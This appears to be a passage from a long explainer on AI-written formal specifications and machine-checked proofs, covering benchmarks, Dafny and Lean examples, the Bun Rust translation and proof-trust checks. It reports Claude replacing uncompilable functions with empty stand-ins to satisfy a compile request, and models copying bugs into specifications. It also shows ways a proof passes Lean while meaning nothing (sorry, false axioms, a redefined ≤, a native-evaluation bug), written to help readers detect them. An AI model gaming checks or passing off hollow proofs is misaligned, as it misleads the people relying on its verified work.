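Lean groups the first two parts, as "if *r* is at least 0 and the list is empty, then *r* is 0". This allows any result for a list that isn't empty. Most of the remaining errors were about meaning, and in 21 tasks the writer had misread the description.

A requirement that looks simple can also depend on an unsolved problem. One of the tasks is to compute the *n*th Fibonacci number that is prime. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such numbers, so nobody can prove that a program searching for the next one will always stop.

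### How AI does it

To autoformalize a statement, a language model translates it into Lean or another formal language. The proof assistant then tries to compile the translation, and the model uses any error messages to correct it. Compilation catches misspelled names and type errors, such as comparing a number with a list, but it doesn't check that the translation means what the original text meant. For example, `1/2 < 1` compiles, but Lean treats these numbers as natural numbers by default and rounds 1/2 down to 0.

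The model also needs definitions. In November 2025 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out that Lean's library couldn't yet express the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture equates two quantities attached to an elliptic curve, and the library defined elliptic curves but neither quantity. Anyone stating the conjecture would have had to define both first, and each new definition could introduce an error.

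Translating a whole proof is a much bigger job. In September 2025 Math Inc. announced that Gauss had formalized a strong version of the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are. Poiroux, who works there, explained in the thread that people wrote a detailed plan dividing the proof into small steps, which Gauss translated and proved. When Gauss got stuck, it reported whether the formal statement seemed wrong, the step was too big or the original text was mistaken, and people then repaired the plan. People also checked the critical Lean statements by hand. Gauss got some lemmas wrong, and in later steps it sometimes skipped them and sometimes used them.

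The largest case so far concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. Maryna Viazovska solved the problem in 8 dimensions in 2016 and, with colleagues, in 24 dimensions soon afterwards. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* describes how she and Sidharth Hariharan, then a master's student, began formalizing the proofs with other volunteers. In June 2025 they launched a website that divided the 8-dimensional proof into tasks anyone could take on. Math Inc. then tried its AI system Gauss on that proof and was surprised to get back a complete formalization. For the 24-dimensional proof, the company gave Gauss only the paper, and Gauss produced about 120,000 lines of Lean.

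A person has to read only the final theorem and the definitions it depends on, such as "packing" and "density", rather than compare all 120,000 lines with the paper. The kernel checks that each step follows, so a mistranslated lemma can waste effort but can't make the final theorem false. But if the definition of "packing" covered only arrangements that repeat in a regular grid, the kernel would accept the proof of a weaker theorem. Such a mistake is fairly easy to spot here, because mathematicians agree on what the sphere-packing problem is. A company's requirements for its own software, however, rarely have a standard version that outsiders know, and the specification of an operating system can run to thousands of lines.

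Gauss's results are better evidence about translating proofs than about translating requirements. A mistake in a lemma usually causes trouble when a later step of the proof needs that lemma, but no later step depends on the final statement, so a mistake there can go unnoticed.

### Erdős problem 124

Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems in mathematics, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. On 30 November 2025, Anh Nguyễn opened a thread for Lean users, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, with the news that Harmonic's prover Aristotle had solved number 124 "all by itself", with a proof in Lean. Within an hour, Buzzard replied that before everyone got excited, somebody who knew the problem should check the formal statement, and somebody should search the literature for an earlier solution. About three hours after the announcement, Bloom wrote that Erdős had asked two versions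 of the question and that Aristotle had proved the easier one.

The problem is about adding up powers. Take the numbers 3, 4 and 7 and list all their powers. Can every sufficiently large whole number be written as a sum of different entries from the list? (Erdős asked this about any set of numbers for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. Here they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.) In the easier version, the list includes the zeroth power of each number, which is 1:

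1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, 64, …

Each entry in the list is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it. Brown's criterion, a known result, then guarantees that every positive whole number can be made by adding entries. The harder version leaves out the 1s, and possibly other small powers, so the list starts at 3 or higher and the criterion no longer applies.

The harder version appeared in a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues, and the easier one appeared in two of his problem collections in 1997. Bloom wondered whether Erdős had meant the harder version and miswritten it, though he called this pure speculation.

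The formalization contained no important mistranslation. Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had proved a correct version of a question Erdős had really asked, and someone comparing the Lean statement with the 1997 text would have approved it. Only someone who knew the 1996 paper, or wondered why a question open for 30 years had such a short solution, would have seen the problem, so it is worth rereading the statement when a proof is surprisingly easy.

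### What the benchmarks show

Benchmarks for specifications need a way to mark them automatically. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, compare a model's specification with one that people wrote. Let *P* be the human precondition, *Q* the human postcondition and *Q̂* the model's postcondition. The model's version is *sound* if it accepts only correct outputs, and *complete* if it accepts all of them:

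$$\text{sound:}\quad P(x) \wedge \hat{Q}(x,y) \Rightarrow Q(x,y)$$

$$\text{complete:}\quad P(x) \wedge Q(x,y) \Rightarrow \hat{Q}(x,y)$$

As a specification for sorting a list, "the output is in order" is complete, since every correctly sorted list passes, but it isn't sound, because an empty list also passes whatever the input. The VERINA benchmark, which has 189 programming tasks in Lean, checks specifications for both properties. Its evaluation first attempts a proof of each property and, if that fails, tests the specification on examples. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, wrote a sound and complete specification for 52.3% of the tasks. It wrote correct code for 72.6% but completed only 4.9% of the proofs. These figures are now mostly of historical interest.

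CLEVER is stricter because the model must prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden one, then write a program and prove that it meets the hidden specification. In 2025 no model did all of this for more than one of the 161 tasks. In 2026 Sosso and colleagues tried the tasks again with agents that could run Lean, search its library and revise their work. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wrote an apparently valid specification for 159 of the tasks over several runs but could prove only 67 equivalent to the hidden ones.

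Most of that gap comes from faults in the benchmark, since a correct specification can't be equivalent to a wrong one. For another 13 tasks, the description was ambiguous, and the AI and the human chose different but reasonable readings. These results call for some caution because the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgments and found them reliable. Still, the best general models of early 2026 seem to have been at least as good as the benchmark's writers at writing specifications for short, self-contained tasks.

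Other results from 2026 look much worse, partly because of how the researchers measured them. Yang and colleagues tested specifications in Rocq on hundreds of examples per task, and required a formal proof that the specification accepted each correct example. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of 164 tasks. Specifications written by experts passed on only 30%, because the AI that had to supply the proofs often failed. The practical maximum was therefore about 30%, so the model's score is little evidence that its specifications were weak.

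*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 openly available models on TLA+, a language for describing systems that move from state to state, such as a group of servers that have to agree. With the best of four prompting methods, 8.6% of attempts passed an automatic check. No attempts passed with the other three, but the failures included missing modules and clashing directories, which have little to do with whether a model understood the requirement.

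The most worrying result concerns programs that already contain a bug. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of them wrong. They gave three models a program and its contest requirement, without revealing whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification. If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make verification fail. The researchers could confirm a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs.

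Most of the other specifications failed to compile, failed verification for some unrelated reason or were too complicated to classify. But in 185 of 2,709 attempts, a wrong program passed. The specification was too weak in 74 of these, and in the other 111 the model had apparently copied the program's behaviour, including the bug. One example shows how this happens. The task is to count the cells in a diamond-shaped figure of size *n*, and a correct program returns 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. A model given only the program wrote a specification requiring that same formula, and verification succeeded at once. It would also have succeeded if the program had contained a wrong formula and the model had copied that.

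Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, so current systems would probably do better with it on. But the remedies they tried helped little. Having the model work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before it saw the program made almost no difference. Adding several rounds of revision raised the success rate on wrong programs from 25% to 29%, but GPT-5.5, the strongest model, did best after one round and then got worse. The revisions may have moved its specifications closer to the faulty code.

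Even incomplete specifications can be useful. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, reports an experiment in which AI-written postconditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. That is a decent result for a bug-finding tool, but postconditions that miss most bugs can't guarantee that a program is correct.

### Checking the translation

Most people first try having an AI translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and comparing the result with the original. A different model should do this without seeing the original, since a model that has seen it may simply repeat it. Back-translation takes little effort and lets people who can't read Lean take part. It should expose a condition that is missing altogether. But the most natural English for `1/2 < 1` is "one half is less than one", which hides the fact that Lean reads these as natural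 numbers by default and rounds `1/2` down to 0. None of the benchmarks above measures how many faults back-translation catches.

Testing depends less on the translator's honesty. Someone collects inputs with correct outputs, which the specification should accept, and inputs with wrong outputs, which it should reject. The wrong outputs are important because a specification that accepts everything passes every test with a correct output. For sorting, the input 3, 1, 2 with an empty output is enough to expose the specification that doesn't require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. *CodeSpecBench* (2026) grades specifications this way, and *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) does something comparable for TLA+ by having a program examine every state a system can reach.

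Ye and colleagues give the example of a program that removes the entry at position *k* from a list, counting from 0. The last position in a list of five is 4, so a precondition that rejects *k* = 4 is too strict, and one that accepts *k* = 5 is too loose. Testing only *k* = 2 would not reveal either error.

The number of errors that testing misses depends on who chooses the examples. According to Sosso and colleagues, an earlier team tested CLEVER's 161 specifications on automatically generated inputs and flagged 18, mostly for being too weak. The later audit found 80 wrong.

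A third check is to prove statements that should follow from the specification. If a sorting specification is right, one can prove that the output has the same length as the input and that its last entry is the largest. If the specification says only that "the output is in order", the first proof fails, which points to the missing condition. In *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, Shafto, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposes doing this for mathematics by deriving consequences from a formal theorem and comparing them with those that mathematicians have stated informally. The method works less well for minor lemmas, whose consequences nobody has written down. In his example, formalizing one theorem took 39 definitions and lemmas, while the whole paper containing that theorem had only 19.

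One should also prove that some input meets the precondition, which rules out a vacuous statement, and that some program meets the specification, which rules out a contradictory one. A prover can help by trying to prove the negation of the statement it was given. The prover Aristotle found several errors in benchmarks this way.

Writing a program and proving that it meets a specification often fails to reveal faults in the specification. In the audit of CLEVER, Claude flagged only 44 of the 81 faulty tasks at this stage (80 had a bad specification and one a bad supporting definition). For 34 of the other 37, it produced a program and a valid proof that the program met the faulty specification. This was much more common when the fault made the specification weaker, because a program can easily satisfy requirements that are too lax but can't satisfy contradictory ones.

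Comparing independent formalizations worked better and exposed most of the faults. Two people or systems each translate the requirement without seeing the other's version, and a prover tries to show that the two are equivalent. If it can't, someone finds out where they differ. GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 together flagged 77 of the 81 faulty tasks and 8 of the 80 sound ones. Their verdicts played no part in drawing up the final list.

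Agreement can be misleading, though. On one task GPT-5.4 made the same mistake as the human author, and the two versions matched. There is also a logical trap. CLEVER counts two specifications *P* and *Q* as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both:

$$\forall f,\;\; \big(\forall x,\, P(f,x)\big) \leftrightarrow \big(\forall x,\, Q(f,x)\big).$$

If both are impossible to satisfy, the same programs satisfy both, namely none. Claude proved two equivalences of this empty sort.

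Disagreement between two formal versions of a requirement is often just as informative when neither is wrong. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write a specification for every reasonable reading of 105 task descriptions. It produced 290, of which only 15 were equivalent to the official ones. The differences often concerned unusual inputs, such as what to return when a list is empty. A person who asked for "the largest number in the list" may never have thought about that case, and once the difference is found, somebody can ask them what they want.

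The last check is expert review. For a benchmark, the research organisation Epoch AI autoformalized 17 Erdős problems and had Bloom review each formal statement. Problem 124 shows why such review is needed, since no automatic check could have found the 1996 paper and determined which version people cared about.

But experts miss many errors. Thakur and colleagues spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and 15 minutes reviewing it, over 100 hours in all, and half of the specifications were still arguably wrong. Most of the errors were in how the writers had expressed an idea in Lean, and automatic tests and comparisons can find many errors of that kind. It makes sense to run these checks first, so the expert can concentrate on whether the statement captures what people want.

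### What a narrow translator would miss

A narrow system is likely to be weakest at translation. Consider the requirement "The exit doors unlock when the fire alarm sounds." A literal translation requires only that the doors be unlocked at the moment the alarm starts, so a door that unlocks for a thousandth of a second and then locks again satisfies it. Anyone who knows what fire exits are for will add that the doors must stay unlocked until somebody resets the alarm, and will probably ask what happens if the power fails. A model whose developers have removed its information about fires, buildings and panicking crowds has no particular basis for raising either point.

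The benchmarks provide little evidence on this because they consist of small exercises with lists, numbers and strings, and none of them tests a deliberately narrow model. One hint comes from the audit of CLEVER, where Claude's incorrect specifications were nearly always fine as Lean but had the wrong meaning, usually because Claude had left out a constraint. If a general model leaves out constraints in tasks about lists, a model that knows far less will presumably leave out more in a task about evacuating a building.

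Translating a requirement is easier when the subject already has a precise vocabulary. Specifying a circuit that divides whole numbers, for example, requires no knowledge of the world. For fire doors, engineers could write formal definitions of "alarm", "unlocked" and "reset", along with the rules that any exit must obey, and leave the narrow system to combine them, but then people would be doing much of the translation again. A general model could translate instead, which brings back the danger of persuasive but misleading explanations. People can reduce that danger by checking the model's specifications against test cases they have chosen themselves, and by giving less weight to what the model says about those specifications.

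A narrow translator could also output questions about anything that seems unclear, as Drexler's design requires. This would work for the empty list, where the gap is visible in the formula. It wouldn't work so well for the fire door, because the literal translation is complete and unambiguous, so nothing in it would prompt a question from a model that has no information about why people need to get out.

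## Producing a program together with its proof

Once people have agreed on a specification, AI systems mostly use trial and error to find a program that meets it and a proof that it does. A model drafts the program and the extra facts the verifier needs, and the verifier either accepts the draft or returns error messages. The model then repairs the program or the proof and tries again until the verifier accepts the draft or the process reaches a set limit.

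*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses about the simplest version of this loop. "Vericoding" is the paper's word for having a model write verified code from a formal specification. The model receives a file with the specification filled in and gaps where the program and proof belong. A script inserts the model's text into the gaps, so the model can't edit the specification. The script also rejects known tricks, such as Lean's `sorry`, which marks an unfinished proof. Then the verifier runs, and any errors go back to the model. On most tasks the model gets five attempts, and it may change the program as well as the proof, for instance by writing a slower program that is easier to reason about.

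### An invariant that has to be right

Loops cause much of the difficulty, because a verifier can't follow a loop through every possible number of passes. It relies instead on an invariant, a condition that must be true when the loop starts and after each pass. The following Dafny program computes *n*² by adding the first *n* odd numbers. For *n* = 3, it adds 1, 3 and 5 and returns 9.

```
method Square(n: int) returns (r: int)
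  requires n >= 0
  ensures r == n * n
{
  r := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
  {
    r := r + 2 * i + 1;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The program is correct, but Dafny reports that it can't prove the last condition, *r* = *n*². After the loop, Dafny can assume only that *i* ≥ *n*, because the loop has ended. That allows *r* to have any value, such as 7.

A sensible first repair is to add `invariant r == i * i` below the `while` line. Dafny can confirm this invariant because both sides are 0 at the start and each pass preserves it. If *r* = *i*² before a pass, the pass changes *r* to *i*² + 2*i* + 1 = (*i* + 1)² and raises *i* by one. But the proof still fails. Dafny can conclude only that *r* = *i*² and *i* ≥ *n* when the loop ends, which allows *n* = 3, *i* = 5 and *r* = 25.

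A human reader can see that *i* stops at *n*, but the verifier needs a second invariant to prove it, `invariant i <= n`. This is true at the start because *n* isn't negative, and it stays true because a pass happens only when *i* < *n*. When the loop ends, *i* ≥ *n* and *i* ≤ *n* together give *i* = *n*, so *r* = *n*², and Dafny accepts the program.

The two repairs didn't change the program. Bursuc and colleagues found much the same on a large scale, with models writing programs easily but struggling with the proofs. A Lean proof would use induction to show that the total after *i* passes is *i*², and choosing the right statement for the induction is a form of the same problem.

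### Automatic verifiers and proof assistants

The choice of tool affects how much of the proof the model has to write, and what people must trust afterwards:

| | Dafny, Verus | Lean, Rocq, Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Invariants and hints; a solver does the rest, or fails without much explanation | The whole proof, though tactics fill in many of the steps |
| Expressiveness | Good for numbers, arrays and memory | Almost any mathematics |
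| What must be trusted to check the proof | The solver and the translation into formulas | A small kernel |

The extra expressiveness matters for some real software. SampCert, described in slides by Lean (2026), generates the random noise that Amazon's cloud service adds to statistics to protect people's privacy. Proving that the noise has the right distribution took over 12,000 lines of Lean and used Fourier analysis from Lean's mathematical library. The proof would be hard to write in Dafny, where one would have to build up the mathematics first.

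In 2025, automatic verifiers seemed much easier for models to use. On a set of 172 tasks that the vericoding benchmark includes in all three languages, at least one of nine models solved 96% in Dafny, 78% in Verus and 44% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics and had seen little program verification in it. Verus also requires models to handle machine integers that can overflow. But in Yao's tests a year later, one general model solved 96.5% of the Lean versions when it had more attempts and better tools. The gap was therefore due more to the models and their setup than to Lean, at least for programs this small. People can now choose Lean for its smaller trusted base without giving up much.

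### What it took people

The standard example of verification by hand is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the central program that controls memory and decides which other programs may run). Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced the proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, plus 600 lines of assembly code that the proof did not cover. The proof was about 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years, nearly half of which went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. That is roughly two lines of C per person per working day. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) notes that the proof rules out crashes and undefined behaviour in the C code.

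HACL\* is a cryptographic library written in F\*, a solver-backed tool. According to Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, researchers and PhD students spent many years writing its 245,000 lines of F\*, from which a compiler generates 135,000 lines of lower-level code. The two projects' figures aren't directly comparable, since the F\* lines contain the programs as well as the proofs. HACL\* has still had several bugs in its nine years of use.

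### Short functions

The vericoding benchmark contains 12,504 specifications. Its headline success rates count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it:

| Language | Specifications | Best single model | At least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The percentages cover only tasks that passed a quality check. The Lean row also leaves out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications. The models together solved 42% of those.

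The 82% figure counts a task as solved if any of the models solved it, so it overstates the ability of any one model. Scoring this way is fair here because the verifier identifies the correct answer, and failed attempts only waste computation. It would be dubious for an essay competition, where someone would still have to pick the best essay.

Most of the tasks ask for a single function, and a typical solution takes under 100 lines. Many come from programming exercises, interview-style problems and the documentation of a numerical library. Success falls as solutions get longer, but the length of the specification predicts difficulty poorly. Bursuc and colleagues give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is short to state but hard to prove. They read a sample of the successful answers and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated, so some of the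 solved tasks were easier than intended.

Progress on such tasks has been fast. In DafnyBench, models only have to add the missing annotations to 782 existing programs. The best model solved 68% in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89% in 2025. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.7% with a system that repairs invariants, assertions and termination arguments in response to the verifier's messages. The paper also reports that passing the verifier and passing ordinary tests measure different things; a specification may leave out speed, for instance.

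### More attempts, or a cleverer search

Yao's results help explain the gains of 2026. He took 423 of the Lean tasks and first repeated the original procedure with newer models, with their extended reasoning off. The best of them, GPT-5.4, solved 24.6%, only slightly more than GPT-5's earlier 22.5%. He then let GPT-5.4 reason before it answered, kept its earlier attempts in the conversation, and gave it a search tool for Lean's library. With ten calls to the model per task it solved 60.3%, and with fifty it solved 95.0%. The ten-call run cost about $65 for all 423 tasks. The fifty-call run used about twice as many tokens, so it probably cost roughly 30 cents per task.

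Progress was less smooth on the hardest 62 tasks, which involved arithmetic with very large numbers. The model had solved 20 of them after 20 calls, 42 after 30, and 54 after 50. Yao tentatively suggests that the model gets stuck on its first strategy and speeds up once it abandons that strategy.

If that's right, trying several strategies side by side should help. Yao built an *agent-guided tree search*, in which a parent agent suggests approaches, sends subagents to try them, and decides which attempts to continue. The first version passed on only the unfinished proofs and solved 67.8% of the tasks with the same budget of fifty calls. Its subagents spent most of their turns looking up lemmas that earlier ones had already found. A later version passed on the full history of each attempt and solved 88.2%. On the large-number tasks, it led the plain loop for much of the run but finished behind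 it, with 73% to the loop's 87%. Some proofs apparently need long, uninterrupted work on one idea, and every decision by the parent agent risks interrupting that work.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Coq. Earlier systems had a model follow a hand-built strategy, often a search over single proof steps. General coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex did better without such a strategy. This is inconvenient for the proposal to use narrow AI, because the strongest results on programs, like those in mathematics, now come from general models with access to a verifier.

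### Whole repositories

Real software consists of many files that depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean projects adapted from existing repositories, 30 of them in Python and the rest in verification languages. The projects contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications, and an agent solves a project only if it proves every specification in it. The best agent solved 27 projects. Ten were not solved by any agent, and on the hardest projects the best agent did not prove any specifications.

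Part of the drop is simple arithmetic. A project has 63 specifications on average. If an agent could prove each one with probability 99%, independently of the others, it would prove all 63 only about 53% of the time:

$$0.99^{63} \approx 0.53.$$

At 1,000 specifications, the chance would be about 0.004%. But the formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because the verifier shows exactly which proofs are missing and the agent can keep working on them. An agent writing ordinary code has no such list of its remaining mistakes.

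The failures Ye and colleagues describe also cluster in specifications that involve several parts of a project at once, such as the requirement that a protocol's messages stay consistent. Agents tend to work on each specification separately, whereas an experienced person would first build a library of lemmas that many of the proofs can share. Being free to choose the program helps agents on easier projects, because they can replace a complicated algorithm with a simple one that meets the same specification. On harder projects, however, they rewrite one function and break proofs elsewhere.

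### A kernel and some cryptography

Agents can get much further when people plan the work. In September 2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reported a verified version of xv6, a small operating system used for teaching at MIT. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, somewhat fewer than seL4, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The researchers had Claude Code write the proofs and didn't read them, because Rocq checks them. They fixed some bugs and removed some unsafe debugging code meant for students, but otherwise kept a kernel that wasn't designed for verification.

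The researchers worked out the overall plan in detail and helped design the layers of specifications between the hardware and the final theorem. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

The proof has about 240 lines for every line of the kernel, compared with about 23 for seL4. Part of the difference comes from a stronger theorem, which covers assembly code and programs running on top of the kernel. Part probably comes from the agents, which have little reason to keep a proof short if nobody will read it. The kernel is also small and built for teaching, so the result is limited evidence about commercial operating systems, which are thousands of times larger. But producing a verified kernel used to take a large team of specialists several years, and this result suggests that the specialists can now concentrate on the design.

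Cryptography suits the method even better, because the programs are fairly small, the standards are precise and mistakes have serious consequences. *libshrincs* (2026) describes a C library for digital signatures with two proofs. One shows that the C code meets its specification, and the other that the specified scheme resists forgery. Both are necessary because even a correct implementation of an insecure scheme is insecure. According to the library's announcement, producing the two proofs would have taken too much expert labour before the language models of 2026.

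### Translating an existing program

Much existing software is written in C and other languages that let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Rust's compiler prevents most such errors, so one way to make old software safer is to translate it into Rust. The translator then has to show that the new program behaves like the old one.

The largest recent example is Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used about 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate its 535,496 lines from Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the story. But people do use the result, and Willison (2026) found signs of the unreleased Rust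 version in his own copy of Claude Code.

There was extensive evidence that the two versions behave alike, but no proof. Bun's test suite doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the team could run it unchanged. On one Linux system the suite has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks, and the Rust version passed the suite on all six combinations of operating system and processor before Sumner adopted it. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to assume it was wrong, and Sumner read many of the files side by side.

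The checks had to guard against some shortcuts. When Sumner asked for every part to compile, Claude at first replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. This met the request as worded, but a theorem about the functions' behaviour would have ruled it out.

Users and developers have since found 19 regressions, all now fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, a function call inside `assert` runs in every version of the program. Claude translated one such line with Rust's `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from the released version, along with the call inside it. As a result, a feature that worked in the developers' test builds broke for users.

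A proof of equivalence would establish, for each function and every input *x*, that

$$\mathrm{new}(x) = \mathrm{old}(x).$$

Another of the regressions shows how this would have helped. An old function read a sequence of bytes in pairs and ignored any byte left over at the end, but its Rust replacement crashed when there was a leftover byte. A prover would have succeeded for sequences of even length and failed for odd ones, with any three-byte sequence as a counterexample.

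Strict equivalence isn't quite what Sumner wanted either, because the Rust version fixes 128 bugs that remain in the last Zig version, and the two programs behave differently wherever one of those bugs appears. A useful theorem would require the two programs to agree wherever the Zig version behaves correctly, and someone would have to define correct behavior for half a million lines of code. Size is also an obstacle, since at xv6's ratio of proof to code, a proof for Bun would be nearly 130 million lines long.

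The AI-made conversion of zlib to Lean falls between the two. Clawdbytes' *When AI writes the software, who verifies it* (2026), a repost of an essay, reports that the Lean version passed the existing test suite. The claim that it behaves like the C version therefore rests on tests, as with Bun, and the proof covers only the round trip of compression and decompression.

Microsoft is rewriting parts of SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in Rust. Its paper *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how people turn the published standard for each algorithm into a specification in Lean, and a tool called Aeneas turns the Rust code into a Lean model. Engineers, with help from AI agents, then prove that the model meets the specification. None of these steps uses the old C code, so its bugs can't carry over. If the standard allows only one output for each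 input, any two programs that meet it must be equivalent.

This is probably the best arrangement where a precise standard exists. Bun has no comparable standard, because much of what it does is imitate another program, Node.js. Aeneas also works on *safe* Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler's guarantees hold. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is not safe Rust, mostly short passages that call C and C++ libraries. Those passages would need a different method, and the libraries would still be unverified.

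### When the program changes

Proofs are tied to a particular version of a program, so even a harmless improvement can break them. Suppose somebody rewrites the loop in `Square` to count down from *n*:

```
  var i := n;
  while i > 0
  {
    i := i - 1;
    r := r + 2 * i + 1;
  }
```

The program still adds up the same odd numbers and returns *n*². But Dafny rejects the file because the invariant *r* = *i*² is now false at the start, where *r* is 0 and *i* is *n*. The new loop needs the invariants *r* = *n*² − *i*² and *i* ≥ 0.

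Verification tools are designed to limit how many proofs a change breaks. In Dafny, proofs about a program that calls `Square` rely only on the specification of `Square`, not its implementation, so they still hold after the change. They would break if the specification changed, for example to make `Square` return an error for large numbers. In Lean, a proof can also depend on the details of a function's definition, and Ye and colleagues note that revising one implementation can invalidate proofs throughout a repository. A new version of the solver or the library can also break proofs, even if the program stays the same.

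When proofs were written by hand, every change to the code took time from the few people who understood the proofs, which helps explain why verified software tended to change slowly. The engineers who write SymCrypt's Rust code do not limit themselves to a subset of the language that suits the proofs, and their code keeps changing, so the verification has to keep up. Agents make this far more practical. If a change breaks a proof, an agent can start from the old proof and revise it until the verifier accepts it.

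However, an organisation that works this way comes to depend on its agents, because nobody is likely to repair 1.6 million lines of machine-written Rocq by hand. If the agents can't restore a proof after an urgent security fix, the owners must either hold back the fix or release the program without a proof. It helps to decide in advance which they will do.

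## Checking a proof and the assumptions under it

Suppose a supplier delivers a program, a formal statement of what it does and a proof in Lean, most of it written by an AI. The buyer opens the file and sees a blue double tick beside the theorem, which means that the kernel has accepted a proof of it. How much that tells the buyer depends on the supplier. The reference manual from Lean separates *honest* proofs, which may contain mistakes, from *malicious* ones, which set out to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. For these, the buyer should go through the whole trusted base:

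| Layer | What has to be true | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | It means what the buyer thinks it means | Someone has redefined the symbol ≤ |
| Axioms | They don't contradict each other | The supplier has assumed the hard part |
| Checker | It rejects every invalid proof | The kernel skips a check |
| Interface code | Unverified code passes data to and from the program correctly | A long network message arrives cut short |
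| Compiler and runtime | The compiled program behaves as the source code says | A memory request overflows |
| Hardware | The processor and memory work as documented | A divider returns wrong quotients |
| Match | The program in use is the one in the proof | Somebody has patched the server since |

The statement, the axioms and the checker determine whether the buyer has a theorem, and the other layers determine whether the theorem applies to the program that runs.

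### Proofs that pass and mean nothing

Take a function that should never return more than 100, from a supplier who hasn't limited anything:

```
def limit (x : Int) : Int := x

theorem helper (x : Int) : x ≤ 100 := by sorry

theorem limit_ok (x : Int) : limit x ≤ 100 := helper x
```

Lean warns about `helper`, whose proof is only the placeholder `sorry`, but `limit_ok` has no gap of its own and gets its blue tick. If `helper` is in another file, the buyer may never see the warning. The command `#print axioms limit_ok` reveals the problem:

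```
'limit_ok' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Lean turns every placeholder into an axiom, so the listing shows it however deeply it is nested. If the supplier instead writes `axiom helper (x : Int) : x ≤ 100`, the listing shows `helper`. This axiom is false for x = 101, so the supplier can prove anything from it.

Most Lean proofs depend on no more than three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` lets people treat related objects as equal, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty collection. Any other axiom needs an explanation. It may be justified, for example if it states an established result that would take too long to formalise, but Rute (2025) reckons that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

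The listing doesn't catch a redefined symbol:

```
instance : LE Int := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩

theorem limit_ok (x : Int) : limit x ≤ 100 := trivial
```

The first line gives ≤ a new meaning, under which every whole number is at most every other. The theorem looks unchanged, the kernel correctly accepts it, and Lean reports that it depends on no axioms. Lean's list of axioms also omits contradictory premises declared above a theorem. To find such tricks, the buyer can write the intended statement in a clean file, where ≤ has its usual meaning, and have a program compare it with the statement that was proved.

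A proof can also rely on calculations done outside the kernel, because the kernel does long calculations slowly. With *native evaluation*, Lean compiles the calculation and runs it as an ordinary program, and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. This adds the compiler to the trusted base, along with any fast code that a library substitutes for a slower definition.

In September 2026 a security company used a bug in Lean to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains. Lean has a function that cuts a slice out of a string. For a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, the logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Lean could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the slice was empty, and by native evaluation, which runs the compiled code,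 that it contained text. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's theorem. The trick was visible in the proof's axiom listing, which showed the three usual axioms and a fourth with `native_decide` in its name, which Lean adds when a proof relies on native evaluation.

Lean's developers fixed the mismatch five days after the report. Up to version 4.28, every use of native evaluation appeared in the axiom listing as `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29, each calculation has its own axiom, so a script that searches only for `Lean.trustCompiler` will miss these newer axioms.

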